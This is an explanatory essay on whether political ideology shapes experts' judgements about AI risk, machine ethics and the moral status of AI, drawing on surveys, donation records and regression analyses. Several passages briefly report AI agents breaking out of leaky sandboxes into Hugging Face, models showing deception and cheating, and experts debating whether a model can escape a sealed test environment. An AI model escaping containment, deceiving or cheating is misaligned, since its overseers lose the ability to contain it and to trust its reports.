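# Political Ideology and Expert Judgement about AI Risk and Machine Ethics

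## What would it mean for politics to shape an expert's judgement?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is, how machines ought to behave and whether an artificial mind could have moral status (matter morally for its own sake). Technical evidence explains part of this disagreement. Political ideology, a connected set of political beliefs and values, might explain another part. Social scientists have tested that idea on the general public much more often than on experts, so it is easy to mistake a finding about the public for one about experts.

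Expert estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future, range from almost zero to near certainty. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Such wide disagreement may lead readers to suspect that something besides evidence influences the estimates. Testing this requires first deciding which part of a disagreement politics might have shaped.

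### One disagreement, taken apart

LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Bengio expects major risks within five to ten years, perhaps sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

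So far this is a factual disagreement, if predictions count as factual claims. It is narrower than it looks, because LeCun has "no question" that machines will one day match humans in every domain, as he says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. The remaining disagreement is about whether people will be able to control such machines, and the two men draw opposite lessons from AI systems that misbehave. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what their makers asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Earlier that year, discussing signs of deception and cheating in other models, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that concerns were no longer merely theoretical.

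Bengio also makes an evaluative judgement, a judgement about what is good or what people owe one another. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Bengio considers even a 1% chance of some outcomes unacceptable, including extinction and the destruction of democracy. LeCun's estimate is so low that this threshold hardly matters. He appeals to values of his own in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), the transcript of a speech at a United Nations event, where he argues that democracy and cultural diversity suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies filter everyone's information. Both men invoke democracy but favour different policies. Bengio wants independent outsiders to examine the companies' safety methods, while LeCun wants open models, which anyone can adapt, and likens limits on access to "medieval obscurantism".

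An expert's forecast about AI does not determine which policies they support. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people should treat it as one. The *AI 2027* scenario team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they expect AI to begin improving itself, in a loop, within two to ten years. The two teams then wrote a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed "wildly" about the long run, but they agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and that current AIs should not run critical systems on their own.

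Everyday wording hides these joins. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that many well-known AI scientists signed in 2023, calls for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory accepts a fact (the risk is more than negligible), a valuation (it belongs with those other dangers) and a policy (the world should work to reduce it). Even the word "risk" is a compound. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes it as

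R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of a hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V the vulnerability of the exposed thing. Evidence bears on H and V. E is a judgement of worth, and for extinction it depends heavily on whether one counts all the lives that people might have lived until the sun burns out.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how often such disputes are about values. They took transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series that leans towards science and technology, and used language models to break each guest's argument into premises. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, pair by pair, to find root disagreements, which are those that do not depend on another disagreement. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11%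 values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually AI will advance and whether its failures will be recoverable.

That is decent evidence against the idea that the two sides simply want different things, at least among guests on one podcast. It is weaker than the percentages suggest, because speakers often leave their values unsaid, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises. Koçak and colleagues also make no claim about why anyone holds a given premise. A guest may sincerely argue for a causal belief that they hold partly because it fits their political outlook. If politics shapes expert judgement of AI risk, it would matter most in the factual premises, and mapping the arguments would not reveal that influence.

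### Measuring ideology

The usual survey question asks people to place themselves on a line from left to right. *10 points versus 11 points* (2016), a methodological article, calls this question one of the standard items in social and political surveys, but the design varies. Moderates can choose the middle number on a scale from 0 to 10, but they have to lean one way on a scale from 1 to 10, which has no middle number.

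People understand "left" and "right" differently, which is a bigger problem for the left-right scale than its numbers. *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?* reports a German survey in which respondents explained in their own words what the two terms meant. Their answers varied with their position on the scale, their education and whether they had an East or West German background. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Methodologists check for it by asking everyone to place the same fictional people on the scale. Placements differ across Europe, although the differences look fairly small among western countries when the question is about policy. Surveys of AI researchers often recruit people who have published papers at international conferences, so their respondents come from many countries. A Chinese, a French and an American engineer who all choose 4 may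 have little in common politically, and pooling their answers can hide a real association or create a false one.

Party is a more concrete measure, since people know how they vote, but it is hard to compare across countries because there is no set way to equate a US Republican with, say, a German Christian Democrat. Other researchers measure moral foundations, which are types of moral concern such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Still others measure cultural worldviews, typically by asking how far people favour hierarchy over equality and individual freedom over collective responsibility. These measures describe the content of people's views in more detail than a single number can, but they can also overlap with the opinions being studied. If a worldview questionnaire asks whether government should do more to restrain industry, the answers will correlate with support for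 regulating AI companies partly because the two questions are similar.

### Who the experts are

No single group is expert in everything at issue. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and what they can do. AI safety researchers study how the systems might escape control or pursue the wrong goals. Ethicists study what people owe one another and, in machine ethics, what moral rules machines should follow and how they could follow them. Philosophers of mind and scientists of consciousness study whether a machine could have subjective experience, meaning that things would feel like something to it. Forecasters specialise in estimating the probabilities of events and learning from their errors. A Turing Award for work on neural networks is no evidence that its holder knows how much risk a society should accept.

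The choice of whom to survey can decide the result. Field surveyed 111 people who had graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, close to strong disagreement, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety group was tiny and came mostly from one fellowship programme, so its exact average is unreliable. But people rarely devote a career to a danger they think imaginary, so it is unsurprising that safety researchers were more worried, and a survey that recruits more of them will find more worry.

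### Where values can get in

Values can influence a field through the people who join it, even before it produces any findings. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan complained to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the worried young staff at AI companies come from the humanities or philosophy and move in circles where talk of catastrophe is common. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and named effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. Neither gave a count. LeCun could also be accused of having an agenda, since he now runs a company founded on the hypothesis that today's language models are not enough. His stake in that hypothesis is commercial and scientific, and may or may not have anything to do with ideology.

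Those who have joined a field then choose what to study. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotyped camps of researchers, commonly called AI ethics and AI safety. The first focuses on present social harms and the second on catastrophic or uncontrollable AI, though many people fit both labels or neither. The camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is and, independently of that, differ in values. The safety agenda is closer to a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future people, while the ethics agenda is closer to an egalitarian concern for those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Even if every study in both literatures were flawless, the overall picture would still reflect those priorities, because there would be no data on questions that nobody had chosen to study.

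Then there is what an expert believed beforehand. Suppose one expert starts with a 1% probability that some danger is real, and another with 20%. Both see a result that is three times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells each of them to multiply the odds by three:

- The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of 3/102, or about 3%.
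- The worrier's odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 40, and an onlooker could easily take this for partisan stubbornness. More evidence eventually narrows the gap. After five independent results of the same strength, the two stand at about 71% and 98%. But evidence about unprecedented technology seldom comes as a series of independent, equally strong results, so different starting estimates can keep experts far apart for a long time.

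Political outlook could influence an expert's factual estimate without any misuse of evidence, by affecting which starting point the expert chooses. In the arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun reasons from a history in which countermeasures follow every technological breakthrough, and Yampolskiy from the fact that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Both are reasonable starting points. Someone who generally trusts markets and institutions to correct their own errors may find LeCun's precedent more natural, while someone without that trust may prefer Yampolskiy's.

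When people talk of bias, they usually mean that an expert accepts evidence for a conclusion they want but would call the same evidence weak if it supported one they didn't want. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Values can also affect how much evidence an expert requires. An expert who dreads a missed catastrophe will call a danger established on thinner evidence than one who dreads needless restrictions, a problem that philosophers call inductive risk. Finally, an expert who moves from a finding to advice has to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and the finding alone can't settle how to weigh them. Values in advice are therefore unavoidable, and they become a problem mainly when the adviser presents them as part of the science.

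### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

Most studies of ideology and AI report predictors, which are characteristics associated with a certain answer when researchers hold other measured characteristics constant. A predictor need not be a cause. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and suggested that explaining those ideas better should come first. That may be right if reading the arguments persuades people. But worried people also look for things to read, and a job in AI safety would make people both more worried and more familiar with the field's terms.

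A correlation between experts' politics and their judgements is similarly hard to interpret. Suppose left-leaning researchers turned out to be more worried about AI. Their politics might have made them so, or they might have concluded that unregulated laboratories are dangerous, warmed to regulation in general and moved left. A third factor, such as age, country or employer, might also have influenced both. And if one political group happens to be right about a technical question, its members' beliefs will be accurate and still correlate with their politics.

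The size of a correlation also matters. A correlation of 0.2 would count as a finding in much of social science, but it accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared is 0.04). Answers to Field's question about overstated risks had a standard deviation, a measure of their typical spread, of 1.19 points. If ideology correlated with those answers at 0.2, an expert one standard deviation to the political left or right of average would differ from the average expert by roughly a quarter of a point, compared with the two-point difference between safety researchers and industry staff.

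Politics could still shape experts' judgement even if the correlation between their politics and their answers is near zero. If nearly everyone in a field shares the same politics, there is too little political variation to produce a strong correlation, even if their shared outlook shifts every estimate in the same direction. Researchers could detect such a shift only by comparing the estimates with those of equally competent people who hold other political views, or with what actually happened.

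Showing that politics distorts experts' judgement would take more than a correlation between their politics and their views. The cleanest test would give experts the same study, with the same methods and data, and randomly vary only whether its conclusion suits their politics. If they rated the methods worse when the conclusion was unwelcome, that would show politics affecting how they weigh evidence. A related test would ask experts to state in advance how far each possible result should change their views, and then check whether their views changed that much. A third would score their forecasts. If experts on the left kept erring in the direction that favours regulation, and experts on the right in the direction that favours leaving companies alone, chance would soon become an unlikely explanation. This test would need near-term forecasts, such as what AI systems will be able to do next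 year or how often they will escape their controls, because a forecast of extinction can't be scored in time to learn from it.

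## What are the politics of the people who count as experts on AI?

Researchers would need enough left-leaning and right-leaning experts to compare the two groups' forecasts. Few AI experts lean right, though estimates of how few depend on which experts are surveyed and how.

The best figures for people who publish AI research come from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey about the possibility of machine minds. In May 2024 the researchers also asked the respondents, who were authors from leading AI conferences and one journal, to place themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Of the 459 who did, 69.5% chose a number below the midpoint of 5, 14.4% chose the midpoint and 16.1% chose a number above it. In a sample of the US public that took the same survey, 44.3% were left of the midpoint and 37.3% were right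 of it.

Most of these researchers are on the moderate left. More than half chose 2, 3 or 4, and only 13% chose 0 or 1, compared with 20% of the public. Very few are firmly on the right: 2.6% chose 8 or higher, compared with 19% of the public. The two groups differ about as much in religiosity as in politics. On a seven-point scale of religiosity, 61% of the researchers chose the lowest point, compared with 33% of the public.

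Only 6.2% of the people invited took part, and about a fifth of those didn't place themselves politically. The invitation mentioned AI but not minds or politics, so strong feelings about those two topics probably didn't determine who took part. Comparing the researchers with Americans is more of a problem because about half came originally from Asia and a third from Europe, and "left" does not mean the same thing everywhere.

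American professors lean left too. Shaw and Siddiqi (2026), in *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, reviewed 24 studies for Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes a wider range of viewpoints in universities. Estimates ranged from 2 to 82 liberals per conservative, and the most rigorous studies tended to give the lowest figures. The AI researchers, with about four people on the left for each one on the right, are not unusual by that standard. Computer science may lean left less than most fields. In one state's public universities, 39% of computing faculty who had registered to vote were Democrats, against 58.5% in social work. Shaw and Siddiqi also describe a well-regarded 2007 study in which professors who had ignored the survey were contacted again and turned out to be slightly more conservative than those who had answered. If the same is true of AI researchers, the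 true share on the right is a little above 16%.

### AI safety researchers and effective altruists

In spring 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 55% called themselves progressive to some extent and four people called themselves conservative. Many of the rest wrote in their own labels. In a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment, roughly 80% were progressive and two people were conservative.

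These samples were loosely drawn. AE Studio recruited through posts on an online forum and promised $40 to a charity for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers directed 37 of their 93 donations to AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers, so people with ties to that programme may have made up a large part of the sample. About 60% of respondents had spent less than two years in the field, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

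The same survey is a rare attempt to measure the moral foundations of people in AI. Berg and colleagues used a version of the questionnaire with three scales:

- traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and social stability
- compassion, which covers care for the vulnerable and fairness
- liberty, which covers personal freedom, the right to wealth and resistance to government control

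Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, while their liberty scores roughly followed a bell curve. Berg and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each respondent's opinions from their personality and moral scores. The liberty score was the most useful for predicting who supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

That lead is worth following, but it is weak. The sample was small, the team looked at many opinions at once, and a ranking of which scores helped predict an opinion doesn't show whether people who scored higher on liberty were more or less likely to support a pause. The liberty scale also overlaps with the opinion it helped predict, since a government would probably have to enforce a pause.

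### Philosophers

Much of the writing on machine ethics and artificial minds comes from philosophers. Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues surveyed 794 members of a large international mailing list in June and July 2018 for *Ideological Diversity, Hostility, and Discrimination in Philosophy*, using a seven-point scale from very left-leaning to very right-leaning. About 75% leaned left, 14% leaned right and 11% were moderate. Two thirds lived in Europe and more than two fifths were students. Of the respondents, 35% specialised in ethics and 17.5% in philosophy of mind, but the survey did not single out people who work on AI.

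Respondents who placed themselves further right tended to report more hostility from colleagues. The correlation was 0.47, so political position accounts for about 22% of the variation in reported hostility. Peters and colleagues also asked how often a colleague's politics would count against them in professional decisions. The table shows the share of each side who said this would happen at least occasionally to a person or piece of work from the other side.

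| Decision | Left-leaning respondents | Right-leaning respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 32% | 20% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 42% | 23% |
| Inviting a symposium speaker | 38% | 12% |
| Choosing between two equally qualified job candidates | 56% | 46% |

These answers describe what people said they would do, and nobody checked them against actual decisions. Peters and colleagues reminded respondents that the questions concerned people who were neither slightly nor very left- or right-leaning, but some may still have had extremists in mind. One wrote that refusing to invite a far-right speaker was no indication of their attitude to the centre right. Still, such numbers are odd in a group where about half said that discrimination against either side was not justified at all. Almost whatever their politics, respondents also felt less willing to stand up for an argument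 they had made when its conclusion favoured the right than when it favoured the left.

### Technology companies

For company staff, most of the evidence is about money. US campaigns must disclose the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a calendar year. Niels Selling, a political scientist at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, has used these records to estimate the politics of people in the technology industry. AI Futures' *Political Views of Employees of AI Companies*, a 2019 article from that research, explains the method. (AI Futures has no connection with the later AI Futures Project.) Each donor first gets a partisanship score:

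partisanship = money to Democrats ÷ (money to Democrats + money to Republicans)

A score of 1 means all the money went to Democrats, and 0 means it all went to Republicans. Donors also get a score on each of several issues. Interest groups publish grades for politicians, and a donor's score on an issue is the average grade of the candidates they support, weighted by the size of each gift. Someone who gives $300 to a candidate with a climate grade of 0.9 and $100 to one with a grade of 0.5 gets a climate score of (300 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 400, or 0.8.

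Selling compared political donors at 31 technology firms with many AI patents, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, to donors at the rest of the thousand largest US corporations. In the 2016 and 2018 election cycles, the typical donor at an AI firm gave 78% of their contributions to Democrats, compared with 59% at the other companies. Even among donors with the same partisanship score, those at AI firms backed candidates who were more liberal on six of seven issues, all except nuclear proliferation.

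Top executives of AI firms were more conservative than their employees but still gave 65% of their political donations to Democrats, according to AI Futures' *Political Views of Leaders of AI Companies*. Top executives elsewhere gave 53% to Republicans. In a later study, Selling and his colleague Pontus Strimling compared 18 sectors. Only workers in arts and entertainment were more liberal than technology workers, Selling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, and no sector was more hostile to established authority. The gap between leaders and staff in technology was the fourth largest of the 18. Selling attributes the pattern more to the profession than to the firms, which would mean that a programmer at a bank resembles a programmer at Google in their politics.

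Donation records leave out anyone who gives nothing or gives too little to be named. They also leave out most foreign citizens, because US law bars them from donating, and this matters in an industry that recruits worldwide. The records include people who are not experts, too. AI Futures points out that its figures count Google's chief executive and a worker in the company's cafeteria equally if both have given enough. And a candidate's grades are only a rough guide to a donor's own views. The 2019 article took donors' support for economically progressive candidates as a sign that AI staff are not hostile to regulation, although earlier studies had suggested that technology entrepreneurs are. But the grade concerned the state's role in the economy generally, and people can favour higher taxes on the rich while opposing regulation of their own work.

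The pattern is less clear outside the United States. Be'ery and Epstein (2025), in *The high-tech elite?*, analysed European surveys from 2012 to 2020 and found that technology workers there also held liberal values, but were neither homogeneous nor wholly distinct as a group.

### Laboratory staff since 2025

Selling's figures for AI firms end in 2018, before Anthropic existed, and some allegiances may have changed since. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "was once a registered Democrat" and gave six-figure sums to support Joe Biden and Senate Democrats in the years before Donald Trump's second term. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, by Pardes and Burke, reports that 15% of donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in what appears to be the 2022 midterm campaign, a larger share than in either of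 the two previous cycles.

Employees of AI laboratories gave far more money in the 2026 midterms. Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth over $880,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, and seemed to favour candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI. In August, Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI employees' donations aligned with those of Anthropic employees and ran counter to their own boss's.

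These donations are better evidence of the donors' views on AI policy than of a general move to the left. Two of the main beneficiaries, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, are Democrats who sought safe Democratic seats, so their donors were mostly choosing between Democrats. Gifts to the super PAC Public First would not register on Selling's partisanship score at all, because the group is bipartisan. Anthropic's staff and executives supplied much of the $3.4 million it raised in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

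The donors are also few. Transformer reports an average of more than $12,500 per donor, so only about 70 people at Anthropic gave the $880,000. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that employees donated to federal races over two years. An interviewee told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho and Waldron's analysis, that such donors are "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions" and the money to act on them.

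### From a lopsided field to a biased one

Berg and colleagues warn that the shortage of conservatives could cause problems in AI safety, especially as the field takes up policy advocacy. Warnings like this assume that people's politics affect how they check arguments. Peters and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Gampa and others, who asked liberals and conservatives to judge the logic of short arguments with political conclusions. Both groups tended to judge the logic by whether they believed the conclusion, so each was better at spotting flaws in arguments for the other side's beliefs.

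If experts are like this too, a field will catch some of its errors only when a few of its members dislike the conclusion. If an editor picked three referees at random from published AI researchers, of whom 16.1% are right of centre, there would be a 59% chance (0.839 cubed) that none was on the right. The chance would be 25% in the US public sample and 91% among the alignment researchers, who include four conservatives in about 125. The few dissenters may also keep quiet, as some of the philosophers said they did. Peters and colleagues think the danger is greatest where experiments cannot settle a question and people rely on intuition. This is the case in much of moral philosophy and in forecasts of human extinction.

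A common reply is that people choose their careers. Shaw and Siddiqi note that an imbalance is not in itself a sign of biased hiring if liberals are keener on academic life, and Peters and colleagues accept that self-selection may be the main cause. This is a fair answer to a charge of discrimination, but a field will have few conservative referees whether it turned conservatives away or they never wanted to join.

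Disagreement within the left is a better answer, because a referee can doubt the assumption in question without being a conservative. Some of the philosophers complained that liberals shut out Marxists and anarchists, and 11 described hostility towards moderates from people further left. In the PhilPapers survey, a poll of philosophers' positions, only about a third chose egalitarianism as their political philosophy. In AI, the ethics and safety camps have severely criticised each other's priorities without much help from the right. But such disputes test only the assumptions on which the left is divided. Colleagues who nearly all score low on traditionalism and mostly have no religion could argue for years without asking whether human beings have a special standing that no machine could share.

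We also can't tell from a field's average politics what its members will conclude about a particular question. The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues leaned further left than the public, but they split 41% to 40% on whether governments should already regulate AI with subjective experience, while 66% of the public were in favour. If average ideology determined a group's view of regulation, the researchers should have been more supportive than the public. Politics might still matter within each group, but the averages can't show it.

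In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism*, Selling offers ChatGPT's sensitivity to racism and sexism as an example of employees' values shaping a product. Those values may have shaped it, but a company that sells to hundreds of millions of people has commercial reasons to avoid racist output regardless of how its engineers vote. Donation records cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

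Several of the philosophers denied that there was a problem. They wrote that conservative ideas had lost in fair competition, and one compared the shortage of conservatives to the absence of creationists from biology. If they are right, the imbalance is a product of good judgement, but they belong to the side they say won. Peters and colleagues add that even a mistaken minority is useful, because it forces the majority to remember why it holds its views. The imbalance matters less when there is another way to check the majority's views. When experts disagree about whether a model can break out of a sealed test environment, engineers can run the model to find out. They have no such test for how much weight future generations deserve, so on that question only the field's own members can correct its one-sided views.

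## Do political views predict who thinks an artificial mind would deserve protection?

Engineers also have no test that could show what people would owe to a machine that felt pain. But there is direct evidence of what experts think, because Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers about both artificial minds and their own politics. Researchers further to the right were less willing to protect an AI with subjective experience. Researchers' politics did not detectably predict when they expected such an AI to exist. Both findings held in the survey's sample of the US public.

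There is reasonable evidence that politics shapes what experts value. The evidence that it doesn't affect their factual judgement is much weaker, because the survey could have missed quite a large political difference in forecasts.

### A forecast and a supposition

Dreksler and colleagues counted both perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain as subjective experience. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience already existed, or would exist by a given year. Researchers' median estimates were 1% for already, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and the public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. The other respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median year for 50% was 2050 among both researchers and the public.

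For the questions about protection, respondents had to imagine that they were confident an AI system had subjective experience, and then say how it should be treated. Someone who thinks machine feelings are impossible therefore judged the same imagined case as someone who expects them by 2030. Differences between their answers should reflect what they value, at least if people can reason from a supposition they find absurd.

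Dreksler and colleagues then ran a regression for each question, a calculation that estimates how much each of several characteristics contributes to an answer:

answer = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × gender + b₃ × religiosity + b₄ × politics + b₅ × AI use + error

The political scale ran from 0 (left) to 10 (right), religiosity from 1 to 7, and AI use from 0 (never) to 6 (more than once a day). Most answers ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The coefficient of interest, b₄, is the average difference in the answer for each step to the right among people who match on the other four characteristics. If b₄ were −0.1, a researcher at 7 on the political scale would score half a point lower than an otherwise similar researcher at 2.

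### What politics predicted

For the forecasts, b₄ was not significant in either group, meaning chance alone could easily have produced a slope of that size. Of the five characteristics, only how often researchers used generative AI predicted their forecasts. The median forecast was 2043 among researchers who used it more than once a day, and 2089 among the 35 who had tried it once or twice and stopped. None of the five predicted the public's forecasts.

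Political views predicted several answers about protection. The table shows the share of each group that agreed with a statement about an AI that has subjective experience. It also shows the groups in which, according to the published account, respondents further to the right agreed less.

| Statement | Researchers | Public | Less agreement further right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law should protect it from harm and mistreatment | 57% | 48% | Both groups |
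| People should care for it and protect it, as they do pets | 48% | 55% | Both groups |
| Society should protect its welfare for its own sake | 46% | 43% | Both groups |
| It should have "computing rights", such as access to energy | 35% | 49% | Public |
| It should have some civil and political rights | 29% | 36% | Public |

The account covers only some of the significant results, so the last two rows don't show that politics was irrelevant among researchers. Large majorities in both groups wanted such an AI to have duties. For example, 81% of researchers and 85% of the public agreed it should be responsible for treating other beings well.

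The researchers are further left than the public, but the table doesn't show that they are consistently more protective. The average researcher placed themselves at 3.6 on the political scale, and the average member of the public at 4.6. If each step to the right lowers support by a tenth of a point, this one-point difference would raise the researchers' average support by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Training, nationality or a career spent building these systems could easily outweigh that.

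Political views may relate to opinions on regulation differently among researchers and the public. Further-right members of the public were less supportive of governments regulating AI with subjective experience now, and more supportive of governments never doing so. Dreksler and colleagues describe no such pattern among researchers. They also don't report whether political views predicted agreement that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, a statement 46% of researchers and 59% of the public agreed with. Because they chose which results to describe, the omission isn't evidence that politics made no difference to answers about danger.

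### Luck, size and nationality

The regressions were exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues did not adjust the significance levels for the number of tests they ran. Based on the survey's items, they tested politics against about 38 questions in each group: one on forecasts, eight on whose expertise matters, nine on rights and duties, six on whose welfare society should protect, and fourteen on governance and risk. Even if politics were unrelated to every answer, about one test in twenty would look significant by chance, or roughly two per group. They report six significant political results among researchers and eleven among the public.

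The overlap between the two groups is stronger evidence than either group's total. Four results appear in both groups, in the same direction. Three are the top rows of the table, and the fourth is that people further right were keener to protect the welfare of businesses. For any one question, the probability of a chance result in one group is 0.05, and the probability of another in the second group with the same sign is 0.025, so the probability of both is about 1 in 800. Over 38 questions, the expected number of such coincidences is 0.05. Answers to similar questions tend to move together, so the four results are not really independent, but chance is still a poor explanation for them.

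The effect among researchers was probably small. Dreksler and colleagues call it slight, and the sample size allows a rough estimate. Each respondent saw only some of the items, so about 215 researchers gave an opinion on legal protection, of whom perhaps 190 had also placed themselves politically. With that many people, b₄ has to be at least about 0.09 in size to reach significance. A slope of that size would put a researcher at 7 on the political scale just under half a point below one at 2, and politics would account for about 2% of the variation in answers. The true effect could be larger than this minimum, but significant results from small samples more often overstate an effect than understate it.

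Probably only about 30 of those 190 people were on the right, and about five of those chose 8 or higher. The slope therefore comes mostly from differences between the left and the centre, and it is not a reliable guide to what a firmly conservative AI researcher thinks.

The low response rate of 6.2% is less of a problem here than for estimates of how many researchers hold a view. If people who care about machine minds were more likely to finish the survey, average support for protection would come out too high, but the slope relating politics to support would stay about the same as long as this happened equally on the left and the right. A false slope would arise only if the survey attracted different kinds of people from each side, such as protective people from the left and unprotective people from the right. That is unlikely because the invitation didn't mention minds or politics.

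A bigger worry is that the regressions controlled for five characteristics but not for region of origin, although half of the researchers came originally from Asia. Dreksler and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people in countries such as China and Japan are more inclined to attribute minds to machines than people in Western countries. If researchers from different regions also use the left-right scale differently, some of the apparent effect of politics could be an effect of upbringing. The public sample offers some reassurance, because 92% of its members came originally from North America and it showed the same pattern.

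### Is it a split between facts and values?

The case for a split is that the same people answered both kinds of question, and the same regression, with the same measure of politics, found a difference in only one. The protection questions also ask people to suppose that a machine can feel, so left and right can't be differing about protection merely because they disagree about whether machines ever will.

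Suspicion of government doesn't explain the pattern either. The same difference appeared on the item about caring for an AI as people care for pets, which mentions no law that a conservative might object to. People on the right also weren't against protecting things in general, since they were more protective of businesses. The political difference seems to be about which things deserve concern.

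A null result for forecasts is harder to interpret, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. If politics lowered support for protection by just enough to detect but shifted forecasts by slightly too little, only the first effect would appear in the account, even though politics had affected both about equally. To show that the effects differ, researchers would need to put the two slopes on a common scale, since one is in years and the other in points of agreement, and compare them directly.

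The forecasts were also very scattered. Among the researchers who named years, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2101 and the standard deviation was 207 years, because some people named dates many centuries away. If all the researchers' forecasts were that scattered, the expected date would have to differ by about ten years per step on the political scale to reach significance. If researchers at 2 on the scale typically expected a feeling machine in 2050 and those at 7 expected one in 2090, most people would call that a large difference, but it would more likely than not have fallen short of significance in the regression.

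The belief most likely to divide people politically or religiously is that a machine could never have experiences. Asking for a date measures this belief poorly, because respondents who were asked to name years couldn't answer "never". A separate question asked for the probability that no AI would ever have subjective experience. The median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public, but a quarter of researchers said 50% or more, and a quarter of the public said 70% or more. A regression on those answers would be a fairer test of whether politics affects factual judgement, but the published account of the regressions doesn't include one.

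The paper also does not report whether politics predicted which tasks people think an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. In the survey, 68% of the public and 43% of researchers said being a therapist would require it, and 61% and 33% said the same of being a fair judge. These beliefs about how minds work affect how soon someone will think they are dealing with one. The evidence that politics does not predict factual beliefs therefore comes from one measure with widely scattered answers, while the evidence that it predicts views on protection comes from several questions and two samples.

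### Whose word would people take?

Politics could also influence whether people believe an AI system feels anything by affecting whose judgement they trust. Hardly anyone will be able to examine a system and decide for themselves, so most people will have to rely on someone else. Dreksler and colleagues asked how important the opinions of eight groups, including the AI system itself, should be in deciding.

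Most researchers rated technical AI experts (77%) and neuroscientists and psychologists (75%) as very or extremely important, while only 32% said so of the public and 23% of policymakers. Researchers further to the right gave more weight to policymakers and the public. In the public sample, people further to the right tended to give less weight to almost every group, and the difference was significant for neuroscientists and psychologists, moral philosophers, and philosophers of mind.

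Conservative distrust of academics could explain both results, but the evidence for it is stronger in the public sample. The right-leaning researchers gave more weight to outsiders, and the account doesn't mention them giving less to any kind of expert. This might reflect a view about democracy rather than neuroscience, namely that a decision with large social consequences belongs partly to the people who will live with it.

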